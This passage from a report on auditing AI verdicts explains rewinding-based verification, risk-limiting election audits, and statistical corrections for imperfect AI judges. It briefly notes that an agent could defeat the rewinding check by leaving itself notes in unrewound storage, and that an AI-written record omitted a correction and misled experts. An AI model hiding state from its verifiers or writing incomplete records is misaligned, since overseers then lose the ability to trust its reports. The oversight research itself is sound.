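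Chen and colleagues' motivating example is a legal contract in which someone must verify that every passage is correct. But a contract that fails because of one bad passage is as unstable as a strict tree, so their theorem covers contracts only if misjudging a small share of passages wouldn't change the verdict.

### Rewinding the AI system

Ziyi Guan, who co-wrote the impossibility result, has since worked with Kalai and others on a more efficient protocol for robust computations. Their paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), starts from a developer's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. Unlike a human witness, who remembers earlier questions and can adjust later answers to fit, a restored model has no memory of anything that happened after its state was saved.

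Their protocol has these steps:

1. The AI system carries out the computation, recording every oracle answer and every intermediate result. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which spreads errors in the same way as the polynomial table above.
2. The verifier checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output, by reading a few random places in the encoded record.
3. The verifier picks oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded question and answer for each, and puts the question to the real oracle.
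4. The verifier accepts only if every answer matches.

The AI system never sends the encoded record, which could be enormous. Each time the verifier wants to read a symbol, it restores the system to the moment when the system fixed the record and asks for that symbol alone. The system can't adapt its reply to the other requests because it has no memory of them. This serves the same purpose as a cryptographic commitment without relying on unproven assumptions, which Guan and colleagues think AI systems may eventually threaten.

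The verifier samples ln 6 / ε questions, about 1.8/ε, and accepts a wrong output with probability at most 1/3. Half of that bound covers the chance that the sample misses every wrong answer, and the other half covers errors in the checks on the record itself. Repeating the protocol makes the probability as small as the verifier likes. The number of oracle questions no longer depends on how many levels the computation has. The prover's work grows in proportion to the length of the computation. After a one-time reading of the computation's description, the verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and output.

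The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Guan and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a digit from a view of only six of its bright pixels, and it was right on 59.4% of random views. The computation queried this classifier, the oracle, on between 256 and 67 million views of the same image and reported whether a majority supported a given digit. That result could typically tolerate 30% to 32% of the answers being wrong. Regardless of the number of views, the verifier needed about 76 oracle queries to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. It would need nine at the 5% risk used for the audits above.

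At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct calculation, and the verifier was slower than a direct calculation until there were about seven million questions. These figures are pessimistic because the oracle in the experiment only looked up stored answers, which took almost no time. If the oracle were a human expert, the expert's work would be by far the largest part of the total time. All the reported runs used an honest prover, so the experiment measured the protocol's overhead, not how well it catches cheating. In a second experiment, on a standard computation without an oracle, the rewinding prover was about twice as fast as one that used cryptography.

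Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the digit experiment shows little. They chose 50 images whose smallest computation had a robustness of at least 1/8, so the results don't show that other images or more complex tasks are robust. For a simple majority vote, the verifier could also have sampled about as many views directly, without the prover. The protocol is useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, as a recursive evaluation does.

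Rewinding is meant to fix the record before the AI system can get any information about which parts the verifier will check. An ordinary audit can easily get much of this benefit if the developer saves all 31,000 judgements to disk before drawing the sample. Rewinding becomes worthwhile when the tree is too large to store or recompute. Even then, the guarantee fails if the AI system has storage that the developer doesn't rewind, such as a file or web page where an agent could leave itself notes about earlier questions.

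Requiring every answer to match causes another problem. In the theory, an honest prover knows the oracle's answers, but an AI judge predicting an expert's answers will sometimes be wrong. If it disagrees with the expert on 1% of nodes, it has only a 47% chance of getting through 76 checks without a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for human checkers: each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim more likely to fail. Allowing a few mismatches helps. If the audit has to detect records in which 30% of the answers are wrong, 14 checks with one mismatch allowed will miss such a record less than 5% of the time, and will pass a judge with a 1% error rate 99% of the time.

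### Which trees meet the conditions

| Approach | Condition on the evaluation tree | Expert checks to certify one verdict at 95% | Do real evaluations meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded proof | A formula exists for every judgement, including the leaves | None | Only where a program can check every step |
| Random checks, strict tree | Someone saves the record before drawing the sample | Nearly every node | Yes, if the developer keeps the record |
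| Debate | An opponent finds and names the faulty node whenever the verdict is wrong | One per dispute | Unknown, and it depends on the AI systems |
| Robust tree | A program combines the answers, and no share up to ε of wrong answers changes the verdict | About 3/ε | Some scored trees |
| Robust tree with rewinding | As above, and the AI system keeps no memory outside the saved state | About 3/ε | Only on simple test problems |

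In its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI is doubtful about robustness in practice. It notes that most real computations have at least one point where a mistake ruins everything. For example, an AI system might restate the problem before gathering evidence, and no amount of good evidence will make up for a wrong restatement. In an evaluation tree, this is an error of splitting. The theory of prover–estimator debate, a later variant of debate, assumes that everyone already knows the right answer at such points, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for arguments in ordinary language.

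There are theorems on how to make an unreliable computation reliable through error correction, and UK AISI lists finding a version for ordinary language as an open problem. Another open problem on its list is how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent, given that human biases tend to be similar across people and over time.

Trees that produce a score come closest to meeting the robustness condition. Suppose an AI judge finds that a report meets 90% of its criteria, all criteria count equally, and the pass mark is 70%. If the report deserves to fail, the judge must have wrongly accepted more than 20% of the criteria. An expert who checks 14 random criteria would then have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the report instead scored 72%, the judge might have wrongly accepted only slightly more than 2% of the criteria, and the expert would need to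 check 149 criteria for the same chance, or all of them if there are fewer.

The number of checks needed depends on the gap between the recorded score and the pass mark. The auditor can see this gap before starting, so the expert can spend most of their time on close cases. This works only if the list of criteria is complete.

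## Election audits that limit the risk of a wrong outcome

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials read randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's. Berkeley statistician Philip Stark introduced the method in 2008, and *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) reports that fifteen US states have laws that authorise or require it. Election officials therefore have years of practice confirming many machine judgements by repeating a few of them. The number of ballots they need depends on the winner's margin, much as the number of checks a scored report needs depends on the gap between its score and the pass mark.

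### Fixing the count before drawing the sample

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a 5% limit, a wrong outcome leads to a full hand count at least 95% of the time. The limit applies only to elections where the reported outcome is wrong, so it isn't the overall chance that the final result is wrong. Only a full hand count can overturn a reported result, so the audit can't harm a correct one.

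The audit has five steps:

1. Officials finish the machine count and fix its results.
2. They generate random numbers in public and use them to choose ballots.
3. Auditors retrieve those ballots and read them by hand.
4. The auditors test the hypothesis that the reported winner did not win. If they can reject it at the risk limit, they stop and the result stands.
5. If they can't, they draw more ballots and test again, and continue to a full hand count if necessary.

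In 2025, Colorado's counties counted ballots until November 14, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025). On November 17, state officials held a public meeting to set a random seed, which a program turned into a list of ballots. The counties finished the audit on November 19, and it confirmed the results.

Anyone who knew the sample in advance could tamper with the other ballots, and officials who saw the sample before the machine's readings were fixed could adjust those readings. For audits that compare the readings with the ballots, *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) therefore requires the voting system to first commit to its reading of every ballot or group of ballots. In Merced County, California, in 2011, auditors posted a computer's readings of all 7,120 ballots online before they started. Four people then contributed two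 digits each to the seed used to draw the random sample. The auditors read 198 ballots by hand, and all matched the posted readings, which confirmed two contests at a 10% risk limit.

Officials also use simpler tools. In November 2026, ten Pennsylvania state employees rolled ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit number (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Georgia published a hash of its 2024 machine tallies, a short code that would no longer match the file if someone changed it.

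A developer who saves the 31,000 verdicts before drawing the sample could add the same safeguards with little extra work by publishing a hash of the file and then rolling dice in front of an outside observer. The file should also contain the questions and evidence behind each verdict.

### What happens when the evidence falls short

In 2024, Georgia's counties hand-counted 442 batches of ballots in an audit with a 5% risk limit. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) reports that 381 batches matched the machine totals exactly, and attributes the small differences in the other 61 mainly to mistakes in the hand count.

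In 2020, Georgia's machine count put Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump by only 0.3%, so officials skipped sampling and counted every ballot. According to the *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) by VotingWorks, which assisted the state, all 159 counties took part and counted just over 5 million ballots between November 11 and 19. Biden remained the winner.

An audit can always go straight to a full hand count. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that anything that makes a full hand count more likely cannot increase the risk. Stopping early without enough evidence can increase it, so Colorado requires audits to escalate. According to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*, if a county's ballots don't satisfy the risk limit, the secretary of state randomly selects more until they do or the county has counted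 every ballot by hand. Colorado Public Radio (2022) reported that the state's risk limit was about 3% and that no audit there had ever led to a full recount.

### A test that can stop at any time

Election auditors don't choose their sample size in advance, so they can't rely on an ordinary confidence limit. They can instead use a test that works like a series of bets.

Suppose that machines report 55% of the votes for Alice and 45% for Bob. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and draws ballots at random. Each vote for Alice multiplies the stake by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, and each vote for Bob multiplies it by 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. If the race was really a tie, the average multiplier is

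½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 1,

so the game is fair. If Alice lost, the average is below 1 and the auditor tends to lose money. A large stake is therefore evidence that she won.

The auditor confirms the result if the stake ever reaches 20. When Alice did not win, this happens at most 5% of the time, for the following reason:

1. Suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as the stake reaches 20.
2. Every bet was fair or worse, so the average stake, over many imagined repeats of the audit, is never more than 1.
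3. No stake is ever negative, and every audit that stopped holds at least 20. If a share q of the audits stopped, the average stake is at least 20q.
4. So 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%.

The argument holds for any number of ballots, so the auditor can check the stake after each one and stop at any point. This is a simple case of Ville's inequality (1939). For a risk limit α, the target is 1/α. Testing for a tie is enough because the risk in a two-candidate race is typically greatest when the race is tied, as *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes.

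The multipliers 1.1 and 0.9 come from the reported shares, so they can work badly when the report is inaccurate. Suppose the machines reported 60% for Alice, which makes the multipliers 1.2 and 0.8, but her true share is 54%. She won, but the stake shrinks over a long run of ballots because 0.54 × ln 1.2 + 0.46 × ln 0.8 is negative. The audit will probably end in an unnecessary full count. An auditor who knew the true share could choose better multipliers and would need about 950 ballots on average.

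Stark's ALPHA method estimates the winner's share from the ballots already drawn and uses that estimate to set the next bet. The proof still holds because the auditor fixes each bet before seeing the ballot it applies to. In some examples, ALPHA needed samples five orders of magnitude smaller than the older method, BRAVO, which always bets on the reported share. *RiLACS* (2021) uses the same family of bets but chooses their size by different rules. Adjusting the bets during the audit would also be useful for AI judges, because a developer's guess about their error rate is likely to be wrong.

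### Ballot polling and ballot comparison

The audit just described is called ballot polling. It uses the machine count only to know who reportedly won and to choose the bets. The average number of ballots follows from how fast the stake grows. With a 10% margin, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

per ballot. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, so the audit takes about 600 ballots. For a small margin m, the growth per ballot is about m²/2, which gives

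n ≈ 2 ln 20 / m² ≈ 6 / m².

Ballot comparison also uses the machine's reading of each ballot. Auditors compare it with their own reading of each sampled ballot. If Alice's reported lead is 10% but she didn't win, the machines must have overstated her lead by at least 10% of the ballots. One misread ballot can overstate it by at most two votes, when a vote for Bob is counted for Alice, so at least 5% of the ballots must have been misread. By the formula for error-free samples, 59 matching ballots are enough to rule that out at a 5% risk limit. For a small margin m, the number is about 6 / m.

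Lindeman and Stark give a slightly more cautious rule that can tolerate some errors. For a margin of m, it requires 4.8 / m ballots at their 10% risk limit. The same formula gives 6.2 / m at a 5% risk limit, or 63 ballots for the 10% margin. At that margin, each ballot where the machine overstated the lead by one vote adds 14 ballots to the audit, and each two-vote overstatement adds 70.

| Margin | Ballot polling, average | Ballot comparison, no errors found |
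|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 150 | 32 |
| 10% | About 600 | 63 |
| 2% | About 15,000 | 312 |
| 0.3% (Georgia 2020) | About 670,000 | About 2,100 |

As with the nodes of a tree, the number of voters hardly affects how many ballots an audit must check. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) puts the winner's lead at nearly 1.2 million out of about 10 million ballots, or 12%. At a 5% risk limit, a polling audit would need to check about 420 ballots on average, and a comparison audit that found no errors would need to check 52.

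Ballot comparison requires a machine record for each ballot and a way to find that piece of paper among millions. Colorado has both, and Verified Voting says that all the counties conducting audits there use ballot comparison. Where the record covers only batches, as in Pennsylvania's audit, officials have to hand-count whole batches, which is much less efficient. Lindeman and Stark note that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 random ballots as from 100 random precincts.

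### Confirming that 80% of the reports are sound

The same test can support a claim about many AI verdicts. Suppose the AI judges passed 900 of the 1,000 reports, and the developer wants to claim that at least 80% are sound. Experts can audit the claim by judging whole reports or checking single nodes.

| Election audit | Audit of whole reports | Audit of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | One report | One node |
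| Reading a ballot by hand | Subtree check of the final verdict | Local check |
| Machine's reading of a ballot | Recorded final verdict | Recorded verdict at the node |
| Machine count | 900 reports passed | 900 reports passed |
| Margin | 100 reports more than the 800 needed | Room for fewer than 100 local errors in 31,000 nodes |
| Full hand count | Subtree checks of all 1,000 reports | Local checks of all 31,000 nodes |

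Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, shows that many election rules can be written as statements that the average of a list of numbers is above 1/2. For a candidate who needs more than 80% of the vote, each ballot for the candidate counts as 1 / (2 × 0.8) = 0.625, and each ballot for someone else counts as 0. The average exceeds 1/2 exactly when the candidate has more than 80% of the vote. The same statistical tests work for reports if "sound" and "unsound" replace the candidates.

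To poll reports, experts judge a random sample from scratch, ignoring the AI verdicts. The auditor multiplies the stake by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 for each sound report and by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 for each unsound one. The bet is fair if exactly 80% of reports are sound. If the true share is 90%, the stake reaches 20 after about 82 reports on average.

Experts judge the sampled reports without seeing the AI verdicts, and the auditor then looks for disagreements. The claim can be false only if the judges wrongly passed at least 100 reports, or 10%. A random sample of 29 reports with no wrong pass is enough to rule this out at a 5% risk limit. This is about half as many checks as an election with a 10% margin needs, because a wrong verdict changes the number of sound reports by one, while a misread ballot can change the margin by two votes. The experts can skip reports that the judges rejected, since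 correcting a wrong rejection would only increase the number of sound reports.

With the faster checking times assumed earlier, judging the 29 reports would take about 500 hours, compared with 17,200 for all of them.

Some errors are likely, so a sensible auditor plans for them. Suppose the auditor expects the judges to have wrongly passed 3% of the reports. Each wrong pass the experts find multiplies the stake by 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3, and every other draw multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.90, or about 1.078. If the first 40 reports contain no wrong pass, the audit stops there. If they contain one, the stake is only 5.6, so the experts continue, and they can stop after 58 reports in total if they find no more. Each further wrong pass adds another 17 reports.

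Comparison is efficient only if the machine count is almost perfect. Georgia officials checked images of 4.2 million ballots from the 2026 midterm election and found 204 discrepancies, about one in 20,000, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). This was a check of all the images, not a risk-limiting audit. The accuracy of the best judge of research reports in the tests by Peng and colleagues suggests about one error in 20. The next table shows how quickly the number of reports needed grows with the share that judges wrongly pass, if the auditor chooses the best bets for that share and the judges wrongly reject none.

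| Reports wrongly passed | Truly sound | Average checks to confirm "at least 80%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 29 |
| 3% | 87% | About 82 |
| 6% | 84% | About 290 |
| 8% | 82% | About 1,300 |

The last figure exceeds the number of reports because the calculation allows the same report to be drawn more than once. Experts who never repeat a report would finish sooner but would still have to judge about half of the collection. The recorded margin is 10% in every row, so it is a poor guide to the workload unless the error rate is also known. Polling would be even slower, requiring about 180 reports if 3% were wrongly passed.

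A developer might make the claim separately for ten subjects, such as medicine and engineering. If the developer certifies the collection only when all ten audits succeed, each audit can use the full 5% risk limit. As Stark explains, if one of the claims is false, the chance that all ten audits succeed is no greater than the chance that the audit of that claim succeeds.

### Nested verdicts

Some elections also have nested counts. In an instant-runoff election, officials repeatedly eliminate the weakest candidate and transfer that candidate's votes, so a mistake in one round can change every later one. Stark's method, which builds on work by Blom, Stuckey and Teague, tests a list of statements, none of which builds on another, so it doesn't have to follow the rounds. One such statement is that one candidate has more first-place rankings than another has mentions of any kind. If all the statements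 are true, the reported winner won, but the winner may have won even if one of them is false.

The link between local errors and final verdicts plays the same role in an evaluation tree. A wrong pass requires at least one local error in its tree, so 100 wrong passes require at least 100 local errors among the 31,000 nodes. Experts can rule out that many errors with 928 local checks that find none. At the average checking time per node, these checks take about 510 hours, almost as long as judging 29 whole reports, but no expert has to judge a whole report.

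However, the test is harder to pass because it also counts local errors that didn't make the verdict wrong. A judge that was wrong on one claim in 20 would make over twelve times the number of errors allowed. The experts would end up checking every node even if most of the final verdicts were right.

Sampling saves almost no checking when an audit must confirm that a single report passes. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) defines a risk-limiting audit for any counting rule as one that verifies that the rule gives the same winners from the paper ballots as from the machine's readings. A single report fits this definition if a program combines the verdicts on its claims. But under the pass rule, one false claim among 25 is enough to fail the report, so a pass is like an election decided by a single vote. The impossibility argument for strict trees also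 shows that sampling saves almost nothing in this case.

### Financial audits that use AI predictions

Financial auditors usually want to know how much of a company's recorded money is misstated, rather than whether an announced result is right. Shekhar and colleagues define a risk-limiting financial audit as one that produces an interval of a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points, that contains the true misstated share with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their method runs many games of the betting test from election audits at once, with one game betting against the possibility that 1% of the money is misstated, another against 2%, and so on. The auditor drops a value once the stake in its game reaches 20. The remaining values form the interval, which is valid whenever the auditor stops.

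The work is for auditors who already have an AI system that predicts misstatements. The system learned from other companies or earlier years, so its accuracy on new accounts is unknown. The method draws transactions by monetary-unit sampling and uses the predictions only for the correction already described, whose size it sets from previous draws. The interval is valid even if the predictions are useless.

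In simulations, auditors sampled until their interval was at most 5 points wide. Auditors who drew transactions uniformly had to inspect every one, unless they also used the fact that the misstated money is at least the amount already found and at most that amount plus the value of everything not yet inspected. Drawing by value required far fewer inspections. Using predictions of the misstatements reduced the number further, and more accurate predictions reduced it more. These results come from artificial accounts where an inspection always reveals the exact misstatement.

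In an audit of AI verdicts, the stakes of each report would replace the recorded value, and the judge's confidence could serve as the predictions. This would also remove the assumption that all ballots have equal weight. Errors in AI verdicts are usually zero or small but occasionally large, a pattern that *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes in both elections and accounts.

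### Without a full hand count

Georgia's officials could count 5 million ballots in nine days because each ballot is quick to read. One expert working full time would need about nine years to judge all 1,000 reports from scratch. Work that no expert can judge as a whole has no equivalent of a full count.

Without a hand count, the guarantee covers less. The stake argument still limits the chance of confirming a false claim to 5%, since it doesn't depend on a hand count. But an election audit that fails to confirm the result goes on to find the right one, whereas the developer would be left with no answer. The developer may also be tempted to start again with a fresh sample. Over five such attempts, the chance of confirming a false claim at least once can be as high as 23%. An election audit prevents this by continuing with the same stake, and a developer can do the same.

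A developer with too few expert hours could also report an interval. If the experts in the 80% example, who planned for 3% wrong passes, have to stop after 20 reports with no wrong pass, they can't confirm that 80% are sound. But by playing the game against other error rates, they can show at 95% confidence that the judges wrongly passed at most 16.5% of the reports, so at least 73% are sound.

Hand counts also contain errors. The Georgia Secretary of State cites a 2012 study by Rice and Clemson universities that found hand-counting error rates of up to 2%, and the largest county error in the state's 2020 audit was 0.73%. Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has a correct interpretation, and they require officials to set the rules for reading ballots before the audit starts. Experts judging research claims have no such rules, and the specialists tested by Huang and colleagues were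 often wrong when working unaided.

When election auditors can't find a ballot, they treat it in the way least favourable to the reported result, which keeps the risk limit valid. The equivalent would be to count a report as wrongly passed if no expert can judge it. If 5% of the reports were like that and all the other verdicts were right, the average audit would grow from 29 reports to about 180.

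The method also depends on accurate and complete paper ballots. Stark stresses that an audit checks only whether officials tallied the ballots correctly, not whether the ballots show what voters wanted. Some voting machines print the ballot for the voter, and experiments have found that voters rarely check the printout. If machines printed the wrong name on enough ballots, a perfect hand count would confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark say that without evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater".

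In recursive evaluation, AI systems often write the record that the experts check. In the example from King and colleagues, the evidence-gathering model left out the agent's correction, so an expert reading only the model's record would have agreed with the wrong verdict. Experts therefore need the original sources, or the agent's own logs, for each node they check. An AI system may also have written the questions in an evaluation tree, whereas the law fixes the contests on a ballot before anyone votes.

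## Experiments on correcting AI judges with small human samples

Unlike election auditors, who want to confirm a result, people who test AI models usually want a number, such as the share of a model's answers that are right. An AI judge can mark every answer cheaply, while experts can mark a few hundred. Two methods combine these verdicts into one estimate. Both are sound when experts mark a random sample of the answers being evaluated, but they often save fewer expert hours than the size of the AI's contribution suggests.

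### Two corrections of the same judge

Suppose an AI judge marks 25,000 short answers to separate questions that aren't part of a larger tree, and accepts 20,750 (83%). Experts then mark a random sample of 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Experts say wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

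The judge's raw figure of 83% is biased unless the judge happens to accept as many wrong answers as it rejects right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

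Their remedy is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let a be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the false-reject rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. If a share θ of the answers is right, the judge accepts a share

p = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a, so θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − r).

In the sample, a is 10 / 40 = 25% and r is 8 / 160 = 5%. The estimate is therefore (0.83 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.05), or 82.9%.

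The other method leaves the judge's error rates out. It starts from the AI average and adds the mean gap between human and AI marks in the sample:

θ = 0.83 + (0.80 − 0.81) = 0.82.

Angelopoulos and colleagues named this prediction-powered inference in 2023. A refined version multiplies the AI's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is lower when the judge's marks are worse at predicting the human marks. Here the best weight is about 0.73.

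| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts only | 83.0% | Misleading, because it leaves out the bias |
| 200 human marks only | 80.0% | 2.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | 82.9% | 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered | 82.0% | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 81.5% | 2.0 points |

The weighted version is as precise as about 400 human marks. Error-rate correction uses the same data but gains almost nothing, because it uses the experts' marks only to measure the judge's mistakes. It does not use the fact that 160 of the 200 answers were right, which is good evidence about θ.

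### Why random selection is enough

Prediction-powered inference is a special case of the doubly robust estimator, which statisticians developed for surveys with missing answers. It allows experts to check some items more often than others:

θ = average over all items of [ m + (R / π)(Y − m) ].

Here m is the AI's mark or a prediction based on it, Y is the human mark, π is the item's inclusion probability, and R is 1 if an expert checked the item and 0 if not. Suppose that the experts check each accepted answer with probability 0.5% and each rejected one with probability 2%. Among about 104 accepted answers they find 6 wrong ones, each of which counts for 200. Among about 85 rejected answers they find 18 right ones, each of which counts for 50. The corrected number of right answers is

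20,750 − 6 × 200 + 18 × 50 = 20,450, or 81.8%.

This works with a bad judge for the same reason that dividing by the inclusion probability gave a correct count of errors earlier. If the judge accepts a wrong answer that has a 2% chance of being checked by an expert, the answer contributes 1 when it isn't checked and 1 − 50 = −49 when it is. On average it contributes 0, which is the mark the expert would give. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still right on average even if the judge marks at random.

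The doubly robust estimator needs only one of two models to be right, either the prediction of the missing answers or the probability of observing them. In most missing-data problems, nobody knows why some answers are missing, so those probabilities have to be estimated. Kim points out that an evaluator who chooses the items at random knows them exactly, so the condition always holds. It would fail if the experts marked the answers that were easiest to check, or if some answers had no chance of being checked.

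Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested the principle with an unreliable signal. They asked models how confident they were in their answers to two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and the image-based MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, every model was overconfident, one by almost 60 points. The researchers used confidence only to sort answers into strata, then drew random samples within each stratum and weighted the results by stratum size. All the right answers were known, so they could simulate each audit 5,000 times and compare the estimates with the truth.

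For GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, the audits showed almost no bias. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every confidence stratum got the same number and 2.46 points when each got a number proportional to its size. Equal allocation was less precise because most answers fell into a few strata, so many labels went to strata that hardly affected the total. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so stratifying by confidence made the estimates slightly more precise with proportional allocation but much less precise with equal allocation.

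AI judges may also make the same mistakes, which makes methods that infer accuracy from how often judges agree unreliable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) used simulations to estimate success rates from three judges without any human labels. The average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' mistakes became more closely linked. When people checked a random 10% of the items, the error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points however closely the mistakes were linked.

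*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* lets the audit probabilities change as results come in. The method estimates how unpredictable the human label is, given what the AI judges said, and sends items to people more often when their labels are harder to predict. Every item keeps some chance of being checked, and each probability depends only on what was known before the draw. The proof doesn't assume that the judges err independently. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' replies, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

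Both figures include the extra labels needed to keep the interval valid whenever the evaluator stops. A conventional 95% interval of that width, calculated once at a sample size fixed in advance, takes about 384 human labels and no AI judge when the true share is near one half. An evaluator who already knows how many labels to collect may not need the adaptive method.

### Why the saving is often at most a factor of two

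The saving from a judge depends on how closely its marks follow the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between the two, unlimited AI verdicts make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat this for right-or-wrong marks, unless it models how the judge's errors vary with the question. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it marks, provided the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time. Human labels are then worth at most two each, so a correction can at best halve the number needed.

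An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and that the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are all rejections of right answers. It then rejects 200 answers, half of them mistakenly. Experts would learn nothing more by checking the 800 accepted answers, which are all right, but each rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the judge instead catches only 60 of the wrong answers, it wrongly accepts 40, and its other 60 mistakes are false rejections, so half of its 120 rejections are still mistaken.

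However the judge's mistakes split between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, at least half of its rejections are of right answers. In the best case above, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. This value approaches but never exceeds 2 as the model's errors become rarer.

Dorner and colleagues then calculated the largest possible saving on real data. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3-70B as judges. The factor was below two, often well below, except when the strongest judges marked a much weaker model, Llama-2-7B. It was also below two for all six chatbots on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. These models are old now, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it marks, so the factor can exceed two with a newer judge only if that judge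 is better than the model it marks.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, each human label could be worth up to 2 / ε labels, or 20 if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes. This could help recursive evaluation, which relies on small checks being easy. Whether a judge is that accurate on a given kind of claim has to be measured, and the usual measure, its rate of agreement with experts, is a poor guide. If 95% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts on 95% of them but saves no labels.

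Kim gives a formula for planning with the same correlation. Suppose that a study wants the precision of n* human marks and has N AI marks. The number of human marks it needs is about

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² n* / N).

If a study would need n* = 200 human marks without AI marks, and the squared correlation between AI and human marks is ρ² = 0.7, then 2,000 AI marks reduce the need to 65 human marks. No number of AI marks reduces it below 60, or below 100 at the ceiling of ρ² = 1/2. The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will collect too few human marks.

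Error-rate correction can do worse than ignoring the judge. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, 56 pairs in all, and collected 413,562 verdicts on MMLU-Pro. They used the error-rate formula to calculate how many human labels each judge would save. Only 6 of the 56 pairs saved any, and none did on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as marking the answers directly. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, where each human label was worth 1.45 labels used without the judge. These figures make the method look better than it is, because they assume that the evaluator can pick known right and known wrong answers for the experts to label, and they leave out the work of finding those answers.

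Lee and colleagues find that, for a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the method helps only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. Even at 90% accuracy, it helps only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are right. When 95% of the answers are right, the judge must be right about 96% of the time. This correction is therefore a poor fit for a tree whose leaves are mostly sound claims. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight avoids this problem because it can set the weight to zero, although estimating the weight from few labels adds some noise.

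### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Sometimes a developer only has to show that a system's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn error-rate correction into a test for this. Let c be the share of failures that the judge flags and w the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. A failure rate exactly at the limit L would lead the judge to flag a share

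w + (c − w) × L

of all answers. The system passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer than this. The word "clearly" covers both chance in the answers the judge marked and the uncertainty in c and w, which come from a small human sample.

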